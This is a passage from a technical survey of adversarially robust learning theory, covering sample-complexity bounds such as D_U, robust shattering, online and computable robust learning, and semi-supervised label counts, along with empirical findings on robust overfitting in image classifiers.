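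Larger data sets must repeat a block. A repeated example has no edges, because replacing one copy would put a+ and a- of the same block into one data set. The graph then splits into cubes of dimension at most n-1, and some orientation divides the edges at every vertex as evenly as possible between incoming and outgoing. For ten blocks, this keeps every out-degree to at most 5. With data sets of size 100, which correspond to 99 training examples, the expected robust risk is therefore at most 5/100 = 0.05.

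In the one-sided version, U(a+) and U(a-) have no common point, so the graph has no edges. One of the learner's lists is always empty, and the learner makes no errors even without training data.

### Why no learner can do much better

Let O be the learner that uses the orientation whose maximum adversarial out-degree is smallest. Montasser and colleagues proved that for every pair (H, U), every learner A and every n, the worst-case expected robust risk of O after 2n-1 examples is at most four times that of A after n examples. The worst case is over all robustly realizable distributions. O therefore needs less than twice as many examples to reach risk ε as A needs to reach ε/4.

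The proof turns A itself into an orientation of the graph for data sets of size 2n:

1. For a data set v, train A on n random draws from v, with replacement. Any given example is missing from the draws with probability at least 1/2.
2. Point all the edges of an example towards v if A, trained without that example, is robustly correct on it more than half the time.
3. These instructions never conflict. Two joined data sets are identical apart from their differing examples, so without those examples A sees the same training samples in both cases. A's label at the shared z agrees with only one of the two examples, so A cannot be right about both more than half the time.

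If q examples in v have outgoing edges, A fails on each of them at least half the time when that example is missing from the training sample. The expected number of failures among the 2n examples is at least q × 1/2 × 1/2 = q/4, so A's risk on the uniform distribution over v is at least q/(8n). If q is the largest such count over all v, the same orientation gives a learner with risk at most q/(2n), which is four times the lower bound, and the best orientation does at least as well.

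The result describes what is statistically possible, not a practical method, because the graph is usually infinite and O has to fix the direction of every edge before labeling anything.

### The dimension D_U

D_U is the largest n for which the graph on data sets of size n has a finite subgraph where every orientation gives some vertex an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. It is infinite if there is no largest n.

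For data sets just larger than D_U, every finite part of the graph thus has an orientation with all out-degrees below a third of the size. A compactness argument extends this to the whole graph, with out-degrees of at most a third. The resulting learner has an expected robust risk of at most 1/3 after D_U examples. Boosting then lowers the risk to ε, in the same way as in the reduction from the agnostic to the realizable case. Montasser and colleagues obtained these bounds, up to constants:

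| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | D_U/ε | (D_U log²(D_U/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | D_U/ε | (D_U log²(D_U/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² |

A pair is therefore robustly learnable exactly when D_U is finite. This settled a question left open in 2019, when the gap between the known bounds was infinite for some pairs.

The lower bound holds only if D_U is at least 2. If H contains all functions and U(x) = X, then D_U = 1 and a single example is enough for any ε. Data sets of two examples have no edges in this case, because both examples must have the same label.

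In the agnostic characterization by Montasser and colleagues, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/ε, in addition to logarithms, because the lower bound is taken from the realizable case. They therefore overstate the result when they describe it as tight up to logarithms. The only lower bound that grows like 1/ε² for a general class and perturbation set is in terms of RS_U.

The fraction 1/3 in the definition of D_U is chosen for convenience, and D_U is meaningful only up to a constant factor. For example, with ten shared blocks, D_U is 15, although d is 10. A data set of size 15 can contain nine blocks once each and the tenth block six times. Such data sets form nine-dimensional cubes, where some out-degree must be at least 5, a third of 15.

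### Why D_U is hard to compute

You can show that the VC dimension is at least d by exhibiting d points and 2^d hypotheses and checking finitely many labels. Showing that D_U is at least n requires exhibiting a finite collection of data sets and then ruling out every orientation of the edges between them. For ten shared blocks, the cube has 1,024 vertices and 5,120 edges, so it has 2^5,120 orientations. Symmetry makes the answer easy to find in this case, but a general pair of hypothesis class and perturbation set has no such symmetry.

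Even deciding whether a data set is a vertex can be difficult, because it requires knowing that h is constant on all of U(x), which may be infinite. Montasser and colleagues point out that no finite number of evaluations of h can therefore confirm a lower bound on D_U. Confirming one requires a direct test of whether h is constant on U(x).

Upper bounds are easier to find, because any orientation or good learner gives one. For halfspaces in infinitely many dimensions and an adversary that can change all but r features, the graph has an orientation with out-degrees of at most r, so D_U is at most 3r while d is infinite. In 2022, the general upper bound was, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of d·d* and v, where v is the VC dimension of the robust loss class.

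### D_U is at most a constant times d

In 2022, Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D_U is at most of order d for every pair. Montasser proved this in 2026 as a consequence of the leave-one-out bound for bagging.

The argument is short, and the count of Hanneke and Shaeiri gives an explicit constant. An edge joins two data sets that share n-1 examples and disagree about the label of some z. Run binomial bagging on the shared examples, see how it labels z, and point the edge to the data set with that label. An example then has an outgoing edge only if bagging, trained on the rest of the data set, mislabels one of its perturbations. This is a leave-one-out error, and there are at most 60d of them. If D_U is n, then n/3 cannot exceed 60d, and so

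D_U ≤ 180d.

A local learner thus orients a graph that depends on all of U. This orientation is good enough for the uniform bound but can be much worse than the best one for the pair.

### Could a simpler dimension do the same work?

Montasser and colleagues also proposed the full-degree dimension, which is defined without orientations. It is the largest n for which the graph on data sets of size n has a finite, non-empty part in which every example of every data set has an edge. They conjectured that, for fixed ε and δ, this dimension determines the realizable sample complexity up to constant factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

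If the adversary cannot change any point, the full-degree dimension is d. Every edge then comes from flipping the label of one point. If flipping any one label in a collection of labellings of n points always gives another labelling in the collection, then the collection contains all 2^n labellings, so H shatters the points.

With larger perturbation sets, a full-degree part need not be a cube. Take four examples A1, A2, A3, A4 and four more, B1, B2, B3, B4. Those with odd numbers have label +1 and those with even numbers -1. Arrange the A's in a circle so that each shares one perturbation with each of its two neighbours, and do the same with the B's. Let H contain eight hypotheses, each robustly correct on exactly one A and one B, in these combinations:

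A1B1, A2B1, A2B2, A3B2, A3B3, A4B3, A4B4, A1B4.

Such hypotheses exist, and all of them give the eight original inputs their own labels. For example, a hypothesis that should be robust on A1 outputs +1 at the two perturbations that A1 shares and -1 at the other two perturbations shared among the A's. Every other A then has mixed labels in its perturbation set. If the adversary can turn a shared point into any other point, no hypothesis is robust there, so no further examples enter the graph.

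Each step along the list, including the step from the end back to the start, replaces one example with a neighbour that has the opposite label. The eight data sets therefore form a closed cycle in which every example has an edge, and the full-degree dimension is 2. Robustly shattering two points would require a two-dimensional cube, which is a cycle of four. H would have to contain all four combinations of two neighbouring A's with two neighbouring B's, but it never contains more than three, so RS_U is only 1.

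| Pair | RS_U | Full-degree dimension | D_U | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shared blocks | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Ten one-sided blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All functions, U(x) = X | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| The cycle of eight data sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

On a cube, counting edges is enough to prove that the out-degree is large. This argument fails for general full-degree structures, because one example can have edges to many others. If all those edges are directed away from it, they add only 1 to the adversarial out-degree of a single data set and nothing to that of the data sets at the other end. A full-degree part of dimension n could therefore have an average out-degree below n/2, and a proof of the conjecture would need a different argument.

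### Is a finite robust shattering dimension enough?

The remaining conjecture from 2022 is that RS_U does not characterize learnability because, for every n, some pair has D_U ≥ n and RS_U below a constant that does not depend on n. The cycle shows only a small gap. Placing k independent copies of it side by side gives RS_U = k and a full-degree dimension of 2k, so the ratio stays at 2 while RS_U grows.

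Montasser and colleagues base the conjecture on an analogy with learning problems with more than two labels. Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which is defined by full-degree structures in the corresponding graph, determines which of those problems are learnable. The Natarajan dimension, which is defined by cubes in that graph, does not determine this. RS_U is also defined by cubes, so one would expect it to miss some hard robust problems.

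The conjecture still appears to be open, though the bound D_U ≤ 180d narrows the search for examples. Any family that confirms it must have VC dimension d of at least n/180, so d must grow with D_U while RS_U stays bounded.

### A simple dimension for online learning

When an adversary supplies the data one example at a time, a simple dimension gives the exact answer. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a game in which the learner sees a perturbed input z in each round and predicts its label. The adversary then reveals the original x and its label y. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible. In the realizable case, some h in H must be robustly correct on every revealed example.

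The dimension L_U is defined using binary trees. Each node holds two inputs, one for each label, that share a perturbation, and each branch corresponds to one of the two labelled examples. L_U is the greatest depth of a complete tree in which, for every path from root to leaf, some h is robustly correct on all the examples along that path. The adversary can force L_U mistakes by presenting the shared perturbation at each node and then following the branch whose label contradicts the prediction.

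To prove the matching upper bound, Ashkezari first solves an easier game in which the learner sees the two candidate inputs and only has to choose between them. The learner keeps the hypotheses that are still robustly correct and chooses the label that would leave the larger L_U, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. To label a perturbation with many possible origins, the learner compares candidates in pairs and outputs a label if one candidate with that label is preferred to every candidate with the other label. Montasser and colleagues use the same method to turn an orientation into a learner. The optimal number of mistakes is exactly L_U. Without the realizability assumption, the number of mistakes in T rounds exceeds the best hypothesis's robust errors by about √(L_U·T), up to logarithmic factors.

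L_U is n for the shared blocks and 0 for the one-sided blocks. For the cycle of eight data sets, L_U is 2 even though RS_U is 1, because the pair at a node may depend on the branch taken before it. The next pair can be B1 and B4 after A1, and B1 and B2 after A2.

However, L_U cannot replace D_U for random data. A finite L_U is sufficient for PAC learning, because running the online learner on independent examples and picking one of its classifiers at random gives an expected robust risk of at most L_U/m after m rounds. But a finite L_U is not necessary, because when U(x) = {x}, L_U is the Littlestone dimension, the standard measure for online learning, which is infinite for thresholds on a line even though d = 1.

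### Learners that must be computer programs

In the results so far, a learner can be any function from samples to classifiers. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) require both the learner and the classifier it outputs to be programs that always halt, with no limit on their running time. In their setting, inputs are natural numbers, and a program can check whether a given z belongs to a given U(x).

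This requirement already affects RERM, on which bagging depends. In one of their constructions, the inputs are pairs (i, j), and each hypothesis outputs +1 on an initial stretch of one row i and -1 elsewhere. The adversary can turn (i, 0) into (i, k) if the i-th computer program is still running after k steps. If the program halts, the set of possible perturbations is finite and some hypothesis labels all of it +1. If the program runs forever, the set is the whole row and no hypothesis does so. A procedure that decided whether the single example ((i, 0), +1) is robustly realizable would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. The robust loss of each hypothesis is still computable, so when a sample is known to be robustly realizable, a program can go through H until it finds a hypothesis that fits.

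Gourdeau and colleagues also define a computable version of RS_U. It is the smallest k for which some program, given any k+1 pairs of centres whose perturbation sets would permit robust shattering, outputs a combination of labels that no h in H achieves robustly. They proved that when a program can list the members of each U(x), a computable learner exists only if this dimension is finite. They also proved that a finite value is not sufficient in the agnostic case.

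Their counterexample has three inputs p, q and r for each logical formula, and one further input for each possible proof. H consists of thresholds on the inputs of the first kind, in the order p, q, r, and every hypothesis labels all the proofs +1. The adversary can turn p into any proof, and r into q or into any valid proof of the formula. It cannot change q. The distribution puts mass 1/2 on (p, +1), 1/6 on (q, +1) and 1/3 on (r, -1). The robust risk then depends on the label of q:

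| | Best risk with q labelled -1 | Best risk with q labelled +1 |
|---|---|---|
| The formula has no proof | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The formula has a proof | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If a proof exists, p and r have a common perturbation, and no classifier can be robust on both. A learner whose excess risk is below 1/6 must therefore label q differently depending on whether a proof exists, so its label for q would reveal whether the formula has a proof. No program can decide this for every formula, and more examples do not help, since the sample contains no information about whether a proof exists.

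This class has VC dimension 1 and computable robust shattering dimension at most 1. Without the computability requirement, the uniform agnostic bound applies and the class is easy to learn. The counterexample therefore does not settle whether a finite RS_U is enough for ordinary robust learning, and no class of finite VC dimension could. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest only that the counterexample might offer insight into that question. The difficulty here is deciding whether two perturbation sets intersect. The definition of the computable dimension avoids this difficulty, because the program has to answer correctly only for centres whose sets are already known to overlap.

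## How many of the examples need labels?

In the realizable case, on the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples are enough if the learner also has plenty of unlabelled inputs. VC_U is the largest number of points whose whole perturbation sets H can label in every combination. Attias and colleagues proved in 2022 that VC_U controls how many examples need labels, up to logarithmic factors that later work removed, although it doesn't control how many examples a robust learner needs in total. When no hypothesis is perfectly robust, their guarantee for learning with fewer labels is weaker, allowing a robust risk of three times the lowest in H.

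In semi-supervised learning, the learner receives m_l labelled examples from D and m_u further inputs from the same distribution without their labels. Labels often cost more to obtain than inputs. For example, a hospital may have a large archive of scans, but a doctor has to read each one to label it.

### When the learner knows which inputs occur

Suppose first that each perturbation set U(x) contains x and that the learner knows the support of D, the set of inputs that can occur. The learner can then discard every hypothesis that gives mixed labels to U(x) for some x in the support. This step keeps any perfectly robust hypothesis. Each remaining hypothesis has equal ordinary and robust errors, because if it labels x correctly, it gives the same label to all of U(x).

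The learner therefore only needs to solve an ordinary learning problem on the support. Any set of points in the support that the survivors shatter is also U-shattered, so the VC dimension of this problem is at most VC_U, and order (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labels are enough. No learner can do better in general, because when D is supported on U-shattered points, knowing the inputs gives no information about their labels, and the classical lower bound applies with VC_U in place of d.

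In the shared version of the three-point blocks, H already fixes the labels of a+ and a-, so labelling either one adds no information. The learner only has to find out which of the two occurs in each block, and it can do this equally well from unlabelled inputs. With 101 blocks and ε = 0.01, the learner still needs more than 312 examples by the earlier lower bound, but they can all be unlabelled.

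The same is true whenever VC_U = 0. No input can then robustly receive both labels, so in the realizable case every label is known in advance. Even the infinitely many pairs of touching balls, which cannot be learned from any finite number of examples, need no labels if the learner knows the support.

### Hypotheses that leave some inputs undefined

Because a finite unlabelled sample does not reveal the whole support, Attias and colleagues replace each hypothesis h with a partial hypothesis instead of discarding any. The partial hypothesis is undefined, and counts as wrong, at every x where h gives mixed labels to the points in U(x). It is the same as the corrupted version of h defined by Cullina and colleagues.

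In *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory* (2024), Attias traces partial classes to Philip Long, who used them implicitly, and to Attias's own work with Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour on finite perturbation sets. Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran developed the general theory in 2021.

A partial class shatters a set of points if it produces every combination of +1 and -1 on them, with no undefined outputs. Under this definition, its VC dimension is exactly VC_U. The VC dimension of the robust loss class can be much larger because its patterns can also mix correct and undefined outputs. In the earlier table of four hypotheses, the loss class shatters two examples, but no partial hypothesis outputs -1 at x_1 or x_2, so the partial class cannot shatter any set containing either point.

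Learning a partial class takes more care than learning an ordinary one, because ERM can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the adversary can turn each of the points x_1, ..., x_N into a common point c, H contains all functions, and every label in the data is +1. A single labelled example shows that c and every x_i must be +1. Yet a hypothesis can be robustly correct on the whole sample and output -1 at every x_i outside it, where its partial version is undefined. If N is much larger than the sample, this hypothesis is wrong at almost every x_i.

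The one-inclusion graph avoids the problem because, for a given set of inputs, it includes only the labellings given by partial hypotheses that are defined on every input in the set. In the example with c, there are only two such labellings, all +1 and all -1, so one label is enough to tell them apart. In general, the graph's edges can be oriented so that each vertex has out-degree at most VC_U, which limits leave-one-out errors to at most VC_U.

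Attias and colleagues used a learner by Alon and coauthors whose bound had an extra factor of log²(VC_U/ε). Aden-Ali and colleagues removed it in 2023 by applying their vote over prefixes to this graph. With probability at least 1-δ, the resulting classifier has ordinary risk at most

9.64(VC_U + ln(2/δ))/m_l.

This bound does not use unlabelled data, so it also removes the logarithmic factors from the earlier result on ordinary risk for robustly realizable data, as in learning halfspaces with a margin.

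Attias and colleagues used a variant of the example above to show that the learner must be improper in general. Let N = 3m, and keep only the functions that output +1 at c and at exactly 2m of the points x_i. Let D be uniform over 2m of these points, all labeled +1. After m examples, a proper learner must still guess which m points D leaves out, so the earlier argument against proper learners also applies to ordinary risk. An improper learner can output the constant classifier +1, which makes no errors. The VC dimension of these classes must grow with m, since ERM achieves low ordinary risk whenever d is finite.

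### From a few labels to a robust classifier

Low ordinary risk is only half of the task, because the classifier may still fail at perturbations. The algorithm of Attias and colleagues, GRASS ("generic adversarially-robust semi-supervised" learner), uses it as a source of labels:

1. Learn the partial class from the labelled examples, aiming for ordinary risk ε/3. Call the result f.
2. Label every unlabelled input with f.
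3. Run a supervised agnostic robust learner for H on these inputs, aiming for excess robust risk ε/3. Return its output g.

The last step minimizes robust risk, so the learner must find a classifier that agrees with f on most inputs and gives their perturbations the same labels. Minimizing ordinary risk instead would not improve on f, which already fits its own labels perfectly.

Each of the two learning steps may fail with probability δ/2. If both succeed, the errors add up as follows:

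- f mislabels at most a share ε/3 of the inputs.
- Under f's labels, the perfectly robust hypothesis fails only on those inputs, so the best robust risk in H is at most ε/3.
- g exceeds this by at most ε/3, so its robust risk under f's labels is at most 2ε/3.
- Going back to the true labels changes at most a share ε/3 of the examples, so the robust risk of g is at most ε.

The second learner has to be agnostic even though the original problem is realizable, because f's mistakes may leave no hypothesis that is robustly correct on the whole sample.

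For halfspaces with γ = 0.1 and a million coordinates, VC_U is at most 100. If ε = δ = 0.01, the bound of Aden-Ali and colleagues, applied with ε/3 and δ/2, gives about 307,000 labels. The lower bound from RS_U means that a learner without unlabelled data needs more than 3.1 million labelled examples. GRASS still needs more than 3.1 million examples in total, but at least nine tenths of them can be unlabelled.

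Unlabelled data do not remove the need for improper learners. In the class of Montasser and colleagues on which every proper learner fails, all the data have label +1, so labels give the learner no information. Proper learners fail there because they lack information about the support of the distribution. Given the support, a proper learner could return any hypothesis that survives the discarding step.

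### How many unlabelled inputs?

In 2022, the best robust learner available for the last step of GRASS used sample compression. Attias and colleagues adapted its analysis to the nearly realizable problem that f creates and obtained an unlabelled sample size of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

The first-order agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri improves this. Neither paper states the consequence, but it follows directly from combining their results. Under f's labels the best robust risk is at most ε/3. Inserting this into the bound, with m_u = K(d + log(2/δ))/ε, gives an excess of at most

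Cε(1/√(3K) + 1/K),

where C is the constant in their theorem. A large enough constant K makes this at most ε/3, and if C were 1, K = 8 would do. The unlabelled sample therefore needs only order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

inputs, with no d* and no logarithmic factor in front of d. The dependence on the best robust risk is essential here. The general agnostic rate would have required 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Unlabelled inputs cannot reduce the total number of examples below the supervised lower bound of order RS_U/ε. This is because labelling all of them could only help the learner, and it would then be an ordinary supervised learner, to which the bound applies.

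| Hypotheses and perturbations | Labels | All examples |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | order (d + log(1/δ))/ε | the same |
| 100 points in ten blocks | order (10 + log(1/δ))/ε | the same |
| n shared blocks | none | order (n + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Halfspaces in p dimensions, balls of radius γ | at most order (1/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε | order (p + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Infinitely many pairs of touching balls | none, if the support is known | no finite number |

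The 2026 bounds also reduce the known benefit of unlabelled data. Attias and colleagues noted that the first step could skip the partial class and learn H itself, using about d/ε labels. For some classes, this was an exponential improvement on the 2022 supervised bounds. A supervised learner now needs only order d/ε labelled examples, so this shortcut saves nothing beyond constants. The remaining saving comes entirely from the difference between VC_U and the number of examples the pair needs.

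### Trying every possible labelling

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues found a simpler method for tolerant learners, which compete with the best hypothesis at a slightly larger radius. Their algorithm runs RERM on every labelling of the unlabelled sample. If some hypothesis is robustly correct on the whole sample under a given labelling, the algorithm adds RERM's output to a list of candidates. It uses the labelled examples only to choose a candidate from this list.

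The list is short because each candidate is constant on the perturbation set of every sampled input. On the sample, the candidates therefore behave like an ordinary class of VC dimension at most VC_U, where VC_U is measured at the larger radius, and Sauer's lemma limits their number to about m_u^VC_U. One candidate comes from the true labelling, and it has low risk after smoothing if there are enough unlabelled inputs. A union bound shows that on the order of (VC_U log m_u + log(1/δ))/ε labels are enough to find a good candidate, although Ashtiani and colleagues state their theorem with 1/ε².

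Tolerance is needed here only because RERM alone can fail. Running bagging on each labelling instead would give a good candidate without tolerance, but would multiply the number of labels needed by the same factor of log m_u. Both versions are slow because m_u inputs have 2^m_u labellings.

### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

Write η for the lowest robust risk in H, which the first-order bound calls R*. GRASS works without change in the agnostic case, but η now enters the sum of errors three times. The classifier f has ordinary risk up to η + ε/3. Under f's labels, the best hypothesis fails where it failed before and where f is wrong, so its robust risk can be 2η + ε/3. The robust learner adds ε/3, and going back to the true labels adds another η + ε/3. The guarantee for g is therefore

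3η + ε.

If η is 0.05, the guarantee allows a robust risk of 0.15 plus ε. Above η = 1/6, the guarantee is worse than that of always predicting the more common label, which has robust risk at most 1/2.

This guarantee uses about VC_U/ε² labels, originally multiplied by a factor of log²(VC_U/ε). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, November 2026) removed that factor, so order (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε² labels are enough. Zou measures how well the best partial hypothesis can match random labels when every undefined output counts as a mismatch. This quantity is at most of order √(VC_U/m), as for an ordinary class of the same dimension. That bound leads to a leave-one-out bound for a learner other than ERM, though it does not make ERM work.

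The first-order bound again gives the size of the unlabelled sample. With a best robust risk of 2η + ε/3 under f's labels, it is of order

(d + log(1/δ))(η + ε)/ε².

Getting to η + ε instead of 3η + ε takes more labels. Attias and colleagues state that the learner needs at least order RS_U/ε² labels, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs. Their proof sketch reuses the supervised construction, where the learner has to find out which centre in each block is more common. A learner that knows the input distribution already knows this, so the sketch doesn't prove the claim for that case.

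A different distribution on the shared blocks does prove that the number of labels must grow with RS_U. All n blocks are equally likely, and within each one a+ occurs twice as often as a-. The label of a- is always -1. The label of a+ is +1 in a random three quarters of the blocks and -1 in the others, and a learner cannot tell from the inputs alone which blocks have which label. The table shows the share of a block's examples on which a classifier can be robustly correct.

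| Label of a+ | Best hypothesis in H | Any classifier with z labelled +1 | Any classifier with z labelled -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (three quarters of blocks) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| -1 (one quarter of blocks) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without a label for a+, the learner is correct on half of a block's examples on average, whatever it does, while the best hypothesis in H is correct on 7/12. With such a label, the learner can be correct on 3/4, because an improper classifier may label the whole block -1. It therefore needs labels from about a third of the blocks to match the best hypothesis. For ε = δ = 0.01, the exact calculation shows that it needs labels from more than a quarter of the blocks, so m_l is at least n/4 even though VC_U = 0. The argument extends to any pair with n robustly shattered points, but it does not give the factor 1/ε².

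Attias and colleagues also state that a learner with only order VC_U labels cannot guarantee any factor below 3/2 in front of η. Their proof sketch has a gap here too. It uses pairs of centres with η = 1/2 and assumes that a learner without labels errs on 3/4 of the examples. But a learner can pick one label at random for both perturbation sets of a pair and err only half the time, which is no worse than η.

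The distribution in the table does give a weaker lower bound. There η averages 5/12, and a learner whose number of labels does not grow with n has a robust risk close to 1/2, so no factor below 6/5 is possible. Adding inputs that every hypothesis labels robustly and correctly lowers η without changing this ratio.

If the theorem of Attias and colleagues is right, the best factor is between 3/2 and 3. The argument above gives a weaker range, between 6/5 and 3. Attias and colleagues posed the exact value as an open question in 2022. The tolerant agnostic learner of Ashtiani and colleagues also has a factor of 3, and Zou's result reduces the number of labels without changing the factor.

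## Why do experiments and other models still find that robustness needs more data?

The optimal bounds show that, for a class of VC dimension d, the hardest robust learning problem takes about as many examples as the hardest ordinary one. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast this with two earlier findings. On some simple distributions, robust learning provably takes more data than ordinary learning, and neural networks often withstand attacks on their training images but not on new ones. Neither finding contradicts the bounds, which are for the worst distribution and a learner that takes a vote among predictors. The first finding is about particular distributions, and the second is about single networks. Some other lower bounds use a different definition of robust error.

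### One distribution instead of the worst one

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known separation. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is normally distributed around yθ, where θ is an unknown vector of length about √p. The noise in each coordinate has variance σ² of order √p, far larger than the signal of about 1, but it averages out over the p coordinates. The learner can therefore set w = y_1x_1 from a single example (x_1, y_1) and label new inputs by the sign of w·x. With high probability, this gives an ordinary risk of at most 1%.

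Now let the adversary change every coordinate by up to a constant γ. Averaging the vectors y_ix_i still works, but it takes on the order of γ²√p examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner of any kind can manage with fewer than order γ²√p/log p. The proof treats θ as random:

1. Given the m training examples, the next positive input is normally distributed around some vector v, and the next negative input around -v with the same spread.
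2. Each coordinate of v is itself normal, with standard deviation √(m/(σ²+m)). When m is small, all p coordinates are probably below γ in size.
3. The adversary can then subtract v from positive inputs and add v to negative ones. Both now have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

The gap that the theorem proves grows with p but is small at realistic values of p. With σ² = 0.4√p and γ = 0.5, one example is enough for an ordinary risk below 1%. The argument rules out robust learning from about 4 examples when p is a million, 30 when p is 10^8 and 240 when p is 10^10. When p is 3,072, the size of a small colour image, it does not rule out robust learning from a single example.

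These results are consistent with the uniform bound. Halfspaces through the origin have d = p, so the bound allows on the order of p/ε examples, and both 1 and √p are well below p. An adversary can still make an easy distribution harder within this bound, as happened with the shared blocks.

Later work gave tight bounds for the Gaussian model in every norm. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) reviews this work, then proves a separation for linear classifiers on well-separated data. The extra examples need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in the Gaussian model.

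The gap also depends on the form of the data. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or -1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for an ordinary risk of 1%, while learning a robust linear classifier takes on the order of √p examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or -1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example. The handwritten digits in the MNIST data set are almost all black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the layer made no noticeable difference.

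*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs an even larger gap. Every coordinate except the last is a random sign, and the label is an unknown Boolean function of these signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary learner can read the label off the last coordinate without any training, but the adversary can erase that coordinate, so a robust learner has to learn the Boolean function. With only 23 coordinates, every learner's average robust accuracy is still below 51% after 50,000 examples.

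Here the two learners need different classes. A class with a robust classifier for every possible labelling must contain all Boolean functions of 22 signs, so d is at least 2^22, or about 4.2 million. The uniform bound therefore also requires millions of examples. Ordinary learning needs no examples only because a single halfspace is always correct. The uniform theorem compares robust and ordinary learning for the same H, and it does not cover the extra examples needed when moving to a richer class to find a robust hypothesis.

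### One network instead of a vote

Adversarial training returns a single network, but the optimal bounds apply to votes over many robust fits. A single fit can fail even when d = 1, and single networks overfit badly in practice. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified nearly all attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of attacked test images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error during training. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the pixels in many small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's loss. The robust test error reached its lowest value soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose while the robust training error kept falling.

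| Images | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to decide when to stop training a smaller network, and got a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in training. Weight penalties and common data augmentations did no better on their own. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled clearly improved the result, lowering the error to 40.2%.

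Early stopping picks a network with a higher robust training error than the final one. RERM would choose the final network, so approximating RERM more closely gave a worse classifier. This fits the theory, but it does not show that networks fail for the same reason as the hypotheses in the table of four, whose mistakes are at isolated points. The samples may instead have been too small for any method to work.

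Noisy labels are another possible cause. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider squared loss and a predictor whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the labels have noise variance s² and the ordinary training loss is r, then the robust loss on new data exceeds the robust training loss by at least

s² - (√r + Lγ)².

With s² = 0.25, r = 0.09 and Lγ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.09. Without an adversary, γ is 0 and it gives 0.16. So the result shows that fitting noise creates a gap, but not that robustness makes the gap larger.

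Researchers still observe robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it is severe for changes of up to 8/255 and mild for changes of up to 2/255. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network with eight methods and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Their own method, one of the eight, had the smallest gap on every data set.

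| Images | Robust test accuracy | Training accuracy minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.3% to 61.9% | 2.9 to 10.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.1% to 37.3% | 3.1 to 15.7 points |
| ImageNet | 43.6% to 47.9% | 8.7 to 19.7 points |

Robust error can be high even when the gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images is small. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which was only 64% to 68% for all eight CIFAR-10 networks. The gap has shrunk from about 50 points in 2018 partly because test accuracy has improved and partly because these networks fit their training images less closely. The best of the eight had a robust error of 38% on the test set and 35% on the training set.

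More data improves robust accuracy but doesn't always narrow the gap. When Luo and colleagues added 50,000 generated images to CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, rose for all eight methods, while the gap shrank for six and grew for two. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

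### Ensembles of robust networks

If the problem is fitting only a single model, a vote over adversarially trained networks might help. Researchers have tested several ensembles, but they used methods other than bagging to make the members differ. The networks in *Strength in Numbers* (2018) differ only in their random starting weights, and the ensemble averages their predictions. In *Learning from Peers* (2025), the members train together on attacks against the whole ensemble.

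*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) comes closest to the theory. It takes a majority vote of three networks trained with different robust objectives and reaches 57.3% robust accuracy. The vote beats each member if the members are diverse enough, whereas earlier attempts to average the outputs had not improved robustness. Three adversarially trained networks in *LOTOS* (2024) reach 60% to 63% on CIFAR-10, but only against attackers who cannot see inside the networks, so these figures are not comparable with those for PGD. Attacking a vote is also harder than attacking one network, so a weak attack can make an ensemble look more robust than it is.

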